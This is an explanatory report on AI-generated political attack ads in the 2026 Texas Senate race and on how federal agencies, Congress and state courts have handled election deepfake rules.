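The B-52s had a serious legal argument. American courts are more willing to excuse a parody that mocks the song it copies than one that borrows a tune to mock someone else, as Cornyn did with Paxton. In 2010 a federal judge ruled against Charles DeVore, a California Senate candidate who had rewritten two Don Henley songs for campaign videos. The music may therefore have been a greater legal risk than the AI likeness of a rival candidate, which drew most of the comment.

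Deseret News reported that "Love Shack" had no AI disclosure. That report is weak evidence on its own because Deseret News made a mistake about the NRSC video, but neither Fox 26 Houston nor Caldwell mentioned a label either.

Paxton responded with his own AI ad on April 7, showing Cornyn on a beach and a water slide and complaining that Trump's agenda was on hold because Cornyn was "on spring break". Cornyn's spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the senator was traveling around Texas and had events in five cities that week (*AG Paxton says it’s time for Cornyn’s ‘permanent vacation’ in new ad*).

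### The summer ads against Talarico

After Paxton won the runoff, outside groups took over much of the AI advertising. Over several days in June, Citizens for Sanity posted six AI ads mocking Talarico. The best known is a 15-second ad that shows him in a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music*, singing a version of "My Favorite Things" about giving girls hormones and "changing the gender of all your offspring". According to Them, an LGBTQ news site, the group bought television time for the ad in Texas, and the ad had no disclaimer. Mediaite's *Pro-Trump PAC Drops AI-Generated Attack Ad of James Talarico In a Dress* put the purchase at six figures. Tuquero found that the group's AI ads had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by June 22. The number of people who saw them was probably smaller, because an impression is counted each time an ad appears on a screen.

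The lyrics could mislead viewers about Talarico's position, even though no viewer would think he had really put on the dress. In an interview on June 8, around the time the ad came out, he said he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another ad in the series had a firmer basis in what he has said. It shows two women discussing a new language called "Talarico", a joke about his use of the phrase "neighbors with a uterus" when talking about reproductive issues.

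*The Era of Deepfakes Is Giving Democrats Heartache* (Egan and Stein, 2026) described the choice Democrats face when an AI ad targets them. They can respond and give the ad attention, or ignore it and risk that voters believe it. Ennis tried to avoid both risks by accusing Paxton and Washington special interests of "distorting James Talarico's likeness with AI" without repeating the song's claims in order to deny them.

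The American Principles Project, a conservative group that campaigns against gender transition treatment for minors, sponsored the harshest ad, which appeared in August. It shows a little girl picking petals off a flower in a field, then cuts to her in a hospital bed, wearing an oxygen mask. Talarico, shown as a doctor, tells her to "keep counting", and a narrator says that "the trans industry preys on confused children". Raw Story's *‘Jail time’ calls surge as 'insane' right-wing AI attack ad airs* (2026) said the group made the ad "on behalf of" Paxton, but gave no evidence that his campaign had commissioned it or helped to make it.

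The 2026 ad's opening copies Lyndon Johnson's 1964 "Daisy" ad, in which a girl counts petals until a nuclear countdown drowns her out. The 2026 ad shows the opponent in the operating room, whereas Johnson's ad neither showed nor named his opponent, Barry Goldwater.

Max Flugrath, a Democratic strategist, called the remake "absolutely insane" and a sign of desperation. Talarico responded in an October ad in which he walks through a warehouse full of televisions playing Republican attacks. "No, I don't support sex change surgeries for kids," he says, according to Shuham.

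### What is false in each ad

AI can falsify a campaign video by inventing a scene, such as a dance that never took place, by making a candidate appear to say aloud what he only wrote, or by inventing the words themselves. The table includes the two September ads.

| Ad | Sponsor | AI label | What is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornyn and Crockett dancing, January | Paxton | Tiny, at the end | The scene |
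| Hunt with a Pomeranian, January | Cornyn | None | The scene |
| Enlarged crowd, February | Crockett | None reported | The scene |
| Old posts read aloud, March | NRSC | Faint, almost throughout | The delivery, plus some invented words |
| "Love Shack", March | Cornyn | Probably none | The scene |
| Cornyn on a beach, April | Paxton | None reported | The scene |
| "My Favorite Things", June | Citizens for Sanity | None | The words |
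| Talarico as a surgeon, August | American Principles Project | None reported | The scene, and the position it implies |
| "King James", September | Paxton | Brief, in small text | The words, though some are real or nearly so |
| Football ad, September | Patrick | Probably none | The words |

The first reports on "King James" did not mention the ad's label. Shuham (2026), in *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?*, reported that small text appeared briefly at the bottom of the screen, saying that AI had generated "certain video content". Paxton's January label began with nearly the same words and then called the footage satire. In September, Shuham did not quote any reference to satire. If there was none, Paxton told viewers that his campaign had used AI to make the pictures but not that the speech was a joke.

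Paxton's "King James" ad resembles the NRSC video in that both show a realistic AI version of Talarico talking to viewers and draw on things he said. The NRSC kept his posts unchanged and added casual remarks around them, while Paxton's writers changed the statements themselves. Patrick's ad, which includes invented tax proposals, departs further from what Talarico said.

How much an ad invents is a poor guide to how badly it misleads. Cornyn's "Love Shack" and the American Principles Project's surgeon ad both rest on an invented scene, and the two words Talarico says to his patient in the surgeon ad hardly count as a misquotation. But "Love Shack" dramatises allegations from a trial record and a divorce petition, while the surgeon ad shows Talarico about to do something to a child that he had publicly opposed two months earlier. A law or label that covers only synthetic footage treats the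 two ads alike.

### Why campaigns turned to AI

Campaign professionals usually cite savings of money and time first. According to Shamy, FP1 Strategies, the Republican firm behind the Hunt ad, said its creative director, Trent Wisecup, produced it in one day. In Campaigns & Elections' *'A Parody Tool'*, Wisecup said an ad for the South Carolina governor's race, set in an AI-generated game show, was also produced in one day. FP1 hired no actors, built no set and charged only its production fee. These are a firm's claims about its own product, but other buyers and sellers describe similar savings. The NRSC told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that AI could save "thousands of dollars and hours, if not days, of work". Julie Sweet of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) said AI appealed most to small campaigns that need many digital ads and don't have a $200,000 production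 budget.

Cheap production helps explain the minor ads of the primary, such as the beach ad, which a campaign might never have bothered to film. It explains less about "King James", because the cost of a camera crew was trivial in a Senate race where Shamy put total advertising at more than $500 million. The appeal of AI in that ad was that it could show Talarico saying lines no crew could have filmed him saying.

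The Hunt ad won four Reed Awards, which are industry prizes for political advertising. Wisecup had told Campaigns & Elections that AI humor works "if you're transparent about it", but the ad had no AI label.

The White House was regularly posting AI-generated images that praised Trump and mocked his critics, and Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that this set the tone for other Republicans. Mike Collins, a Senate candidate in Georgia, defended a deepfake of his opponent by saying, "Our team is doing it just like the White House." Isabel Linzer, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Tuquero that the administration's use of AI imagery was a "really normalizing force".

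Most campaigns held back from using generative AI in 2024. The Center for Democracy & Technology found that they were wary of a bad reaction from the press and public. The tools were also weaker until Google and OpenAI released much better video generators in 2025. Even that autumn, David Kanevsky, a Republican pollster, told NOTUS that he did not think AI would "show up in ways that voters see in their advertising". By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 164 AI-generated or AI-enhanced ads, backed by nearly $80 million. Many did not disclose the AI, according to *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026). The project later put the total at $137 million, which means that over 40% of the spending came in the last weeks of the campaign.

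Republicans accounted for 88% of that money. Differences in familiarity with AI cannot explain a gap that large. AAPC's *2026 Member Survey* (2026) found that 57% of consultants used AI at work every day, up from 34% a year before, and Axios reported that 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic ones used it daily. Democrats were using AI for research and fundraising emails but mostly kept it out of their ads. Several of their strategists told Shuham that voters' concerns about authenticity and corporate power outweighed any advantage from synthetic video.

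Among Republicans, each campaign's use of AI ads made it harder for the next to abstain. Kreps called this "competitive boundary-pushing", in which others adopt a tactic "rather than risk a perceived disadvantage". In January, for example, Cornyn called Paxton's AI ad pathetic and released his own the same day.

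## Federal rules on AI in campaign ads

Federal law required Paxton to show who paid for "King James" and, if the ad ran on television, to say that he approved of it. It did not require him to disclose that the ad's depiction of Talarico was AI-generated. No federal statute deals with AI in campaign ads, and in 2024 the Federal Election Commission (FEC) decided not to write a rule on it.

### What a sponsor has to disclose

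The FEC's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of "Public Communication"* (2022) requires an ad paid for by a candidate's committee to name that committee as the payer. A group that advertises without any candidate's permission must give its own name and contact details. These rules apply to television, radio, mass mailings and paid online ads. They generally don't apply to a video that a campaign posts on X for free, although Paxton's ad named his campaign as its sponsor.

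Television ads must also include the candidate's spoken approval. If it is a voice-over, the ad must show a clearly identifiable picture of the candidate, according to the regulation in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). The ad must end with a written version of the approval, shown for at least four seconds in letters at least 4% of the picture's height, according to the FEC. That is about 43 lines on a high-definition screen.

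Federal rules required television ads to state who had approved them in legible text for at least four seconds. They did not require "King James" to disclose whether Talarico had said the words in it. The ad's AI disclosure was voluntary, so the campaign could make it as small and brief as it liked.

The rule requires the candidate to give a voice-over "by himself or herself", so a campaign that cloned its own candidate's voice for the approval line would arguably break it. There is no sign that Paxton's campaign did this. The rule did not prohibit cloning Talarico's voice for the rest of the script.

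### Public Citizen's petitions

Public Citizen, the advocacy group that later testified for SB 893 in Texas, tried in 2023 to persuade the FEC to apply an older law to deepfakes. Its first petition failed in June, when the commissioners split 3–3, one vote short of the four they need to act. Commissioner Allen Dickerson said the agency had no power over such ads. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's president, called the result "a shocking failure even for a notoriously feckless agency", according to Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* (2023).

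The group returned in July with a petition that identified the law it had in mind, and 50 Democratic lawmakers led by Adam Schiff wrote in support, the Associated Press (2023) reported. That law is section 30124 of title 52 of the U.S. Code, on "fraudulent misrepresentation". It contains two bans:

- A federal candidate, or the candidate's employee or agent, may not fraudulently pretend to speak or act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages them.
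- Nobody may fraudulently pretend to speak or act for a candidate or party in order to raise money.

The provision grew out of the 1972 presidential campaign, when Richard Nixon's operatives published documents falsely attributed to Edmund Muskie, a potential Democratic opponent, according to Truthout's *FEC Faces Calls to Regulate Deceptive AI in Campaign Ads*.

Public Citizen argued that a campaign that uses a deepfake to attribute invented words to an opponent is fraudulently speaking "for" that opponent. The FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2023), which invited public comment on the petition, described the exceptions Public Citizen wanted. Parodies that do not aim to deceive would remain legal, and so would ads with a sufficiently prominent notice that AI had generated the material and that the events were fictitious.

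After receiving more than 2,000 comments, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) declined on September 19, 2024, less than seven weeks before the presidential election, to start writing a rule. In *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the FEC gave as its reason that the statute is "technology neutral" and already covers fraud committed with AI. The commission said it would deal with particular technologies case by case.

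The FEC instead issued an interpretive rule, which states how an agency understands existing law. *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) lists AI-assisted media with forged signatures and physically altered documents as possible means of committing the same fraud. It also states that the interpretation binds neither the commission nor the public. Commissioners approved the rule 5–1, with Democrat Ellen Weintraub voting against it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024).

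Weissman had already accused the agency of preparing to "punt on a simple request" in Public Citizen's *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*. The two Democrats who voted for the interpretive rule, Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), were more positive, but in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* they called it "a small piece of the puzzle" and asked Congress to do more.

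### Why the ban fits Paxton's ad poorly

The commission's statement confirmed that fraud committed with AI still counts as fraud, which was hardly in doubt. It did not adopt Public Citizen's view of what the fraud is. In the FEC's account, the legal question is whether a person fraudulently claims to be acting for another candidate or party. A sponsor who gives its real name at the end of an attack ad makes no such claim.

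Earlier cases show how much depends on the sponsor's name. The fullest account of them is *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition*, in which Cooksey, the commission's Republican chairman, explains why he voted against a new rule. In 2000 the campaign of Gloria Matta Tuchman, a Republican running for Congress in California, sent voters a letter attacking her Democratic opponent. The letter had the letterhead and return address of the Orange County Democrats. The only sign of its true origin was very small print on the back flap of the envelope. The commission found reason to believe that Tuchman had broken the law.

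The commission reached the opposite conclusion in 1993 about a satirical mailer from the National Republican Congressional Committee, the party's campaign committee for House races. The mailer attributed false statements to a candidate but identified its real source, and the commission saw no fraud "of the type required". In 2014 it applied the same reasoning to a website that damaged a California candidate named Aanestad, because nothing on the site suggested he had produced it.

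The 1993 mailer is a close print equivalent of "King James". Paxton was a federal candidate and meant to damage Talarico, so much of the first ban applies to him. But viewers who watch as far as Paxton's approval message could not think Talarico's campaign had made the ad. The invented line about six genders misrepresents Talarico's beliefs, and the FEC does not read the statute as covering that kind of misrepresentation.

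Public Citizen's proposed rule might have covered the ad. In its petition, the group asked for a clear and conspicuous notice both that AI had generated the material and that the events were not real. Paxton's small, brief label apparently disclosed only the use of AI, so his campaign would have had to rely on the parody exception.

Even a rule written as Public Citizen wanted would not have covered many of the other ads in the race. The first ban applies only to federal candidates and people working for them, so it does not cover Patrick, who was running for state office, or an independent group such as Citizens for Sanity. It usually would not cover the NRSC either. Public Citizen warned against treating the rule as "a panacea".

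The ban would fit well if Paxton's campaign had anonymously released a deepfake of Talarico announcing that he was leaving the race, because the campaign would have been pretending to speak for him. The second ban would have applied if anyone had used Talarico's likeness to collect donations under false pretences. Courts in Texas have already heard similar fundraising cases that didn't involve AI. In 2010, a federal judge there ruled against the founder of the "Republican Victory Committee", who had raised nearly $50,000 by posing as a representative of the Republican Party.

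### An agency without a quorum

The FEC could not have acted on the ad during the campaign, however the law was interpreted. It has six seats and needs four commissioners for any important decision, but it had only two from the start of 2026 until at least early December. Trump fired Commissioner Ellen Weintraub in early 2025, two Republicans resigned, and the quorum lapsed on May 1, 2025. A third Republican, Trey Trainor, left five months later to run for Congress in Texas.

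Without four members, the commission could not open investigations, issue fines, write rules, give formal legal advice or hold public meetings, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). In one lawsuit it had to tell the court that it could not authorise its own defence, as the FEC (2026) wrote in April. Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that staff kept publishing campaign finance reports and flagging excessive contributions. More than 300 enforcement matters piled up, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

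Neither way around the FEC was of much use to Talarico. A person whose complaint the FEC has ignored for 120 days may sue the commission, and may eventually win the right to sue the alleged offender directly. For a complaint filed on September 8, when the first reports of "King James" appeared, that period would have ended on January 6, 2027. The Justice Department can also prosecute knowing and willful violations without waiting for the FEC, but it would still have had to prove that Paxton pretended to speak for Talarico's campaign.

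Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the Federal Election Commission in February 2026. The Senate Rules Committee approved them in a party-line vote on December 1 (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was due to vote on the evening of December 7. *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, a press release from the reform group Issue One, describes them as confirmed, but it was issued that day before the vote, and the result is unconfirmed.

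Restoring the quorum would allow the FEC to make a decision on deepfakes but would not make one likely. The commission would have two Democrats and two Republicans, and every action would need all four votes. Stow worked with Trainor, who opposed an AI rule, and Woodson worked for the former chairman Lee Goodman, according to NOTUS. Goodman argued in 2018 that a proper sponsor's notice creates "a strong presumption against finding misrepresentation". The nominees may not share their former colleagues' views, but if they do, a complaint about a deepfake ad that properly identifies its sponsor would fail even with a quorum.

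### The fake Biden call in New Hampshire

Another federal agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), regulates broadcasters and telephone calls. In September 2024, it fined the political consultant Steve Kramer $6 million for commissioning a call that used an AI clone of President Biden's voice. Thousands of New Hampshire voters received the call that January, two days before the state's presidential primary. It told them to save their vote for November. The Dallas Express cited the fine in its article on AI in Texas politics.

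The FCC could fine Kramer because he used the telephone network and lied about who was calling. His calls displayed a number belonging to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping a write-in campaign for Biden. The fine was based on the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids callers to transmit false caller information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Kramer would have faced the same charge if he had hired a human impressionist and displayed the same number.

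The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the FCC ruled that a voice cloned with AI counts as artificial. Campaigns therefore generally need a person's consent before they send an AI-voiced call to a mobile phone, whether or not the message is true.

Neither law applies to a video on television or X. Paxton's campaign could show millions of viewers an AI-generated Talarico without anyone's consent, but it would have needed permission to play the same voice in a call to a voter's mobile phone. The difference comes from Congress's long-standing concern with unwanted calls, rather than a judgement that fake audio is worse than fake video.

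New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. He had said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. The caller ID case that led to the fine was easier to prove because the government did not have to show that the call had kept voters from the polls.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed both banning deceptive AI ads and requiring labels on them. Democratic Senators Amy Klobuchar and Chris Coons and Republican Senators Josh Hawley and Susan Collins introduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act in September 2023. It would ban anyone from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" AI-generated audio or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. Content is materially deceptive if a reasonable person would believe the fake speech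 or conduct was real, or would get a fundamentally different impression from an altered recording than from the original.

The bill exempts satire, parody, and news reports that make clear the material's authenticity is in doubt. It has no 30-day window. A candidate shown in a prohibited ad could ask a court to stop its distribution and award damages, but would have to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

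Under this bill, Talarico could have sued Paxton or an outside group himself in September, an option that neither the FEC nor Texas law gave him. His best evidence would have been the conversational half of "King James". The NRSC video would have been a harder case, since most of what it attributes to him is accurate. A judge would also have had to decide very quickly, in the middle of a campaign, whether an ad was parody.

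Klobuchar and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, introduced the AI Transparency in Elections Act in March 2024. It would require a clear notice on political ads whose images, audio or video AI has substantially generated, with an exception for minor edits such as cropping or color correction. Under this bill, Paxton could have kept his whole script if he had made the notice more prominent. The FEC would enforce the bill, so in 2026 nobody could have imposed a penalty for failing to label an ad.

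The Senate Rules Committee approved both bills in May 2024, each by a vote of 9 to 2, but neither became law before that Congress ended. Klobuchar reintroduced the ban in March 2025. Any bill pending in the current Congress expires on January 3, 2027. Axios described federal legislation as "essentially nonexistent" the week Paxton's ad came out, and in October Walker found that Congress had still set no standard.

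An earlier bill, the 2023 REAL Political Advertisements Act, would have had the FEC define AI-generated content and work out the labels. Another dealt only with fake audio. Cooksey cited these proposals as evidence that the agency lacked the power Public Citizen wanted it to use. This inference is weaker than the rest of his argument, because legislators often write bills to settle doubts about existing law.

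Axios reported in the summer that Democrats wanted to require disclosure if they won Congress in November. They have since won enough seats to take control of the Senate in January, but most bills there need 60 votes, so they will still need some Republican support. They will then need the signature of the president, whose White House has popularised AI images of his opponents.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

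While those bills stalled, Republicans in Washington tried to limit what the states could do. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing laws that regulate AI systems for ten years. The bill had no exception for elections, but it exempted criminal provisions and laws that treat AI the same way as other technology. The Texas ban would probably have qualified for both exemptions, because it is a criminal law that does not mention AI. A state law that imposed only civil fines for unlabeled AI ads would have been much less likely to survive.

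In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee briefly agreed on a five-year version. It would have exempted state laws protecting a person's name, image, voice or likeness, unless they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The exemption might have covered some election deepfake laws, but candidates and campaigns would have had to argue in court over what the phrase meant. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole measure.

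Trump took up the idea in an executive order that December. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his advisers to draft a federal law that would replace many of them. The draft was to leave alone state laws on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI. The order did not list election deepfakes among these exceptions, but it allowed for others.

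The order also asked the Commerce Department to identify state laws that force AI developers or "deployers" to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. A campaign that uses AI to make an ad is arguably a deployer, so a law requiring AI labels could fit that description. But an executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress to override them. About 31 states still regulated political deepfakes in October 2026, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count that Walker cited.

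### Arguments over a federal standard

Supporters of federal rules worry about the effect on voters as well as on the candidate in the video. Public Citizen told the FEC that voters who cannot separate fact from fiction will increasingly doubt the value of voting. Lindenbaum and Broussard made a narrower argument that fits the Texas ads better. They conceded that a foreign government or other "rogue actor" would probably ignore a labelling rule, but expected an ordinary campaign to obey one when attacking its opponent. Paxton's campaign had a treasurer, a sponsor's notice and a reputation to protect, so a clear federal rule would very likely have changed the size of its label.

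Cooksey opposed a rule against deceptive AI ads because of the First Amendment as well as the FEC's limited powers. He argued that such a rule would restrict political speech because of its content, and he expected a court to strike it down because less restrictive alternatives exist. He also wrote that AI lets people without money for studios or consultants produce good campaign material. Trainor took a similar view in *Artificial intelligence is free speech, let’s treat it that way*. Brendan Carr, who now chairs the FCC, objected on partisan grounds when that agency proposed AI notices for broadcast ads in 2024. In *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024), he linked the plan to a Democratic Party campaign to change the rules just before an election.

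The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, supported the FEC's decision for a different reason. It prefers laws that prohibit conduct regardless of the tool used. This principle has merit, since a lookalike actor can also deceive voters. But it only helps if the law prohibits the conduct, and section 30124 does not prohibit candidates from inventing an opponent's words in ads that run under their own names.

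Later events have weakened some of Cooksey's practical objections. He called the use of AI in federal campaigns "relatively minimal" and most of the concerns theoretical. By late October 2026, researchers had identified more than 200 AI-made ads, according to *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026). Cooksey also expected voluntary labels and watermarks to help voters, but many ads in the Texas race had no label or one that was easy to miss.

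His legal objections are stronger, but they apply much more to a ban than to a label. The less restrictive alternative he cited from the Supreme Court was disclosure. He also suggested that fabricated statements resemble defamation, which state courts already handle. A candidate suing for defamation would have to show that the opponent knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The case would almost certainly outlast the campaign, so any award of damages would come too late to inform voters that Talarico had never said "Let there be six genders".

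## Other states' deepfake laws and how courts have treated them

Neither Congress nor the FEC has set a rule on AI ads, so a campaign's freedom to use an opponent's likeness depends mostly on the state. In August 2026, 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count in Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). California and Hawaii had also passed such laws, but federal judges struck them down.

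Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes only for a set period before an election, while Maryland bans them all year. The other 26 states with laws on political deepfakes allow them with a disclosure. Colorado and Utah require more detail in the disclosure than most, such as who created the deepfake and when.

The October count of 31 states that Walker cited equals those 29 plus California and Hawaii, so it probably includes laws that nobody can enforce. Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that Judge Susan Watters ruled in September for a political action committee accused of breaking another state's new deepfake law, apparently Montana's. Whether her ruling protects anyone else is unconfirmed.

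Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present* counted 28 states with laws on political deepfakes in January 2026. Some coverage of the Texas ads gave a larger number that included deepfake laws of every kind, most of which deal with sexual images. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) found that 45 states had laws on sexually explicit deepfakes by July 2025.

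Every state election deepfake law has passed with support from both parties, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*. The laws have done much worse in court.

### How judges test these laws

The First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. When someone challenges a deepfake law, a judge usually asks three questions:

1. Does the law restrict speech because of its content? A law that covers only videos of candidates, or only false ones, does.
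2. Does it cover only speech that the Constitution leaves unprotected, such as defamation or fraud? Those categories are narrow and typically require proof of real harm.
3. If the law goes further than that, can it pass "strict scrutiny"? The state must prove that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive law would serve it.

States usually lose on the third question. The Texas court in *Ex parte Stafford* applied the same test to the true source provision.

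Even a knowingly false statement can have constitutional protection. The leading case is *United States v. Alvarez*, from 2012. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor, a lie that Congress had made a crime. The Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three. Four of the six justices refused to recognise a general exception for false statements and wrote that the usual remedy for a lie is to answer it with the truth. The other two applied a less demanding test that left more room for narrow laws against lies that cause specific harm.

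Parody has its own legal protection. In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a fake liquor ad with an invented interview in which the televangelist Jerry Falwell recalled having sex with his mother in an outhouse. Small print labeled it a parody. A jury found that nobody could reasonably take it as fact, but still awarded Falwell damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award in *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988). It held that a public figure cannot recover damages for such distress without showing that the publisher made a false statement of fact, either knowing it was false or with reckless disregard for the truth.

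That decision helps Patrick a great deal because his writers, like *Hustler*'s, wrote ridiculous first-person lines for a public figure. It helps Paxton less because viewers could reasonably take the conversational lines in his ad, and perhaps the altered one about six genders, as fact.

### California's two laws

California's laws followed a video that Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", released in July 2024. The video, which Kohls labeled parody, used an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice to make her call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom replied that manipulating a voice like this "should be illegal", according to Spoto's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Newsom signed two bills on September 17, and Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to their own account in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*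 (2024).

AB 2839 applied to people who posted deepfakes. It banned audio or video in which a candidate appeared to say or do something they had not, if a reasonable person would think it authentic and it was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. It also banned similar fakes of election officials and voting machines. Satire was legal only with a label. Anyone who received a banned video could sue for damages, even if the defendant had only reposted it.

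In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of the state's election deepfake law in October 2024 and struck it down on August 29, 2025. He accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest, and California cited real examples, including the fake Biden call in New Hampshire. But he found that the law discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate and ignored those that helped. The law also went beyond defamation and fraud, since plaintiffs did not have to show that anyone had suffered harm.

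The state failed to prove that less restrictive measures would not work. Mendez pointed to existing claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement as alternatives. He also relied on an expert who described Community Notes and Grok, X's chatbot, as fact-checking tools that could work on a large scale.

That is the least convincing part of his reasoning when applied to the Texas ads. X users did attach an accurate note to the NRSC's video of Talarico, but people who see an ad on television would not see a note on X. Correcting a false claim to a medal is also far quicker than correcting "Let there be six genders". California's expert had warned that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for a reply to catch up.

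Mendez's argument about the label was stronger. The required text was so large that it would have filled the whole screen in many of the plaintiffs' videos. He added that a mandatory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". His 2024 order left in place one modest requirement, a spoken notice on audio-only messages, but in 2025 he struck down the entire law.

The second law, AB 2655, would have required large online platforms to remove some deceptive election content, label other content and give Californians a way to report it. Mendez ruled in August 2025 that the law is overridden by Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, so he did not decide whether AB 2655 violates the First Amendment. California has agreed not to enforce it against online services, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering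 Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), a filing by lawyers for some of the challengers.

The state appealed that September and in January 2026 asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to revive AB 2655. X, the video platform Rumble and the satirical site The Babylon Bee are among those opposing it. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reported that Rumble, the Bee and Kohls argued in their brief that California had not shown that such content "has ever deceived a single voter". No Ninth Circuit decision was known as of early December 2026. The appeal concerns only AB 2655, and there is no sign that California has challenged the ruling against AB 2839.

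### Hawaii's law

Hawaii's Act 191 was more carefully drafted than AB 2839 in some respects. It covered only "advertisements" that supported or opposed a candidate or ballot question, and only if a reasonable viewer would believe the person had really said or done what the ad showed. It applied from February of each election year through the general election. A first offense was a petty misdemeanor, but a person who intended to cause violence could face a felony charge.

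Act 191 was formally a ban, but in practice it was mostly a strict labeling rule. A campaign could avoid the ban by adding a notice that the media had been manipulated by technical means and showed speech or conduct "that did not occur". In a video, the notice had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text.

The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who posts about politics, challenged the law before anyone had tried to enforce it. O'Brien wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs, one of which read "Satire and parody require labels". She said she would not post them while the law was in force.

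The state argued that Act 191 did not cover the Bee because no reasonable person would believe its satire. The Bee replied that people regularly believed it, and gave examples of readers mistaking its headlines for news. Judge Shanlyn Park agreed with the Bee. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), she noted that the law had no exception for satire and that O'Brien's images looked remarkably like the governor.

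Park accepted that sincere parody can still mislead some viewers, which complicates Allen Blakemore's defence of Patrick's ads as parody. She treated this as a reason to strike down the law, because the law would punish protected jokes along with frauds.

Park ruled on January 30, 2026, three days before the law was due to take effect for the election year. She agreed that Hawaii had a compelling interest, though she noted that little research supported the legislature's claims about election violence. She ruled against the law because the state had not shown that less restrictive measures would be inadequate. The state's expert conceded that better media literacy would help people spot deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching it would cost more than a ban. In response, Park cited a Supreme Court precedent that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency".

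Park also found the law too broad and too vague. The state's lawyer admitted at a hearing that it could apply to a private message that only one person saw. Speakers had to guess whether a post created a "risk" of changing someone's vote, and prosecutors could judge that risk according to their politics. Park permanently barred the state from enforcing the law. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, called her decision an important victory for satirical commentary.

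Whether Hawaii appealed is unconfirmed. According to Axios, the state passed a different law in July that prohibits deepfakes in ads without the subject's consent. If that law has no exception for parody, it could be even harder to defend, because politicians rarely consent to ridicule. California also turned to a different law, which requires disclosures on AI-generated images whether or not they concern an election.

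### The Minnesota cases

Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes is still in force, but the federal courts have not yet decided whether it is constitutional. The 2023 law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake without the consent of the person depicted in order to injure a candidate or influence an election. It applies only within a 90-day window, and only to fakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them. Since 2024, a candidate convicted under the law can also lose the nomination or the office. *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota* sets out the statute's main terms.

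Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, sued over Minnesota's law ten days after Kohls filed the California case. In January 2025 the trial judge, Laura Provinzino, refused to suspend the law while the case went on. She held that Kohls was in no danger from it because he labeled his videos as parody, including the Harris video on which he had based his California case. She also excluded testimony from one of the state's experts, a Stanford professor who had used AI to help prepare it and cited articles that did not exist.

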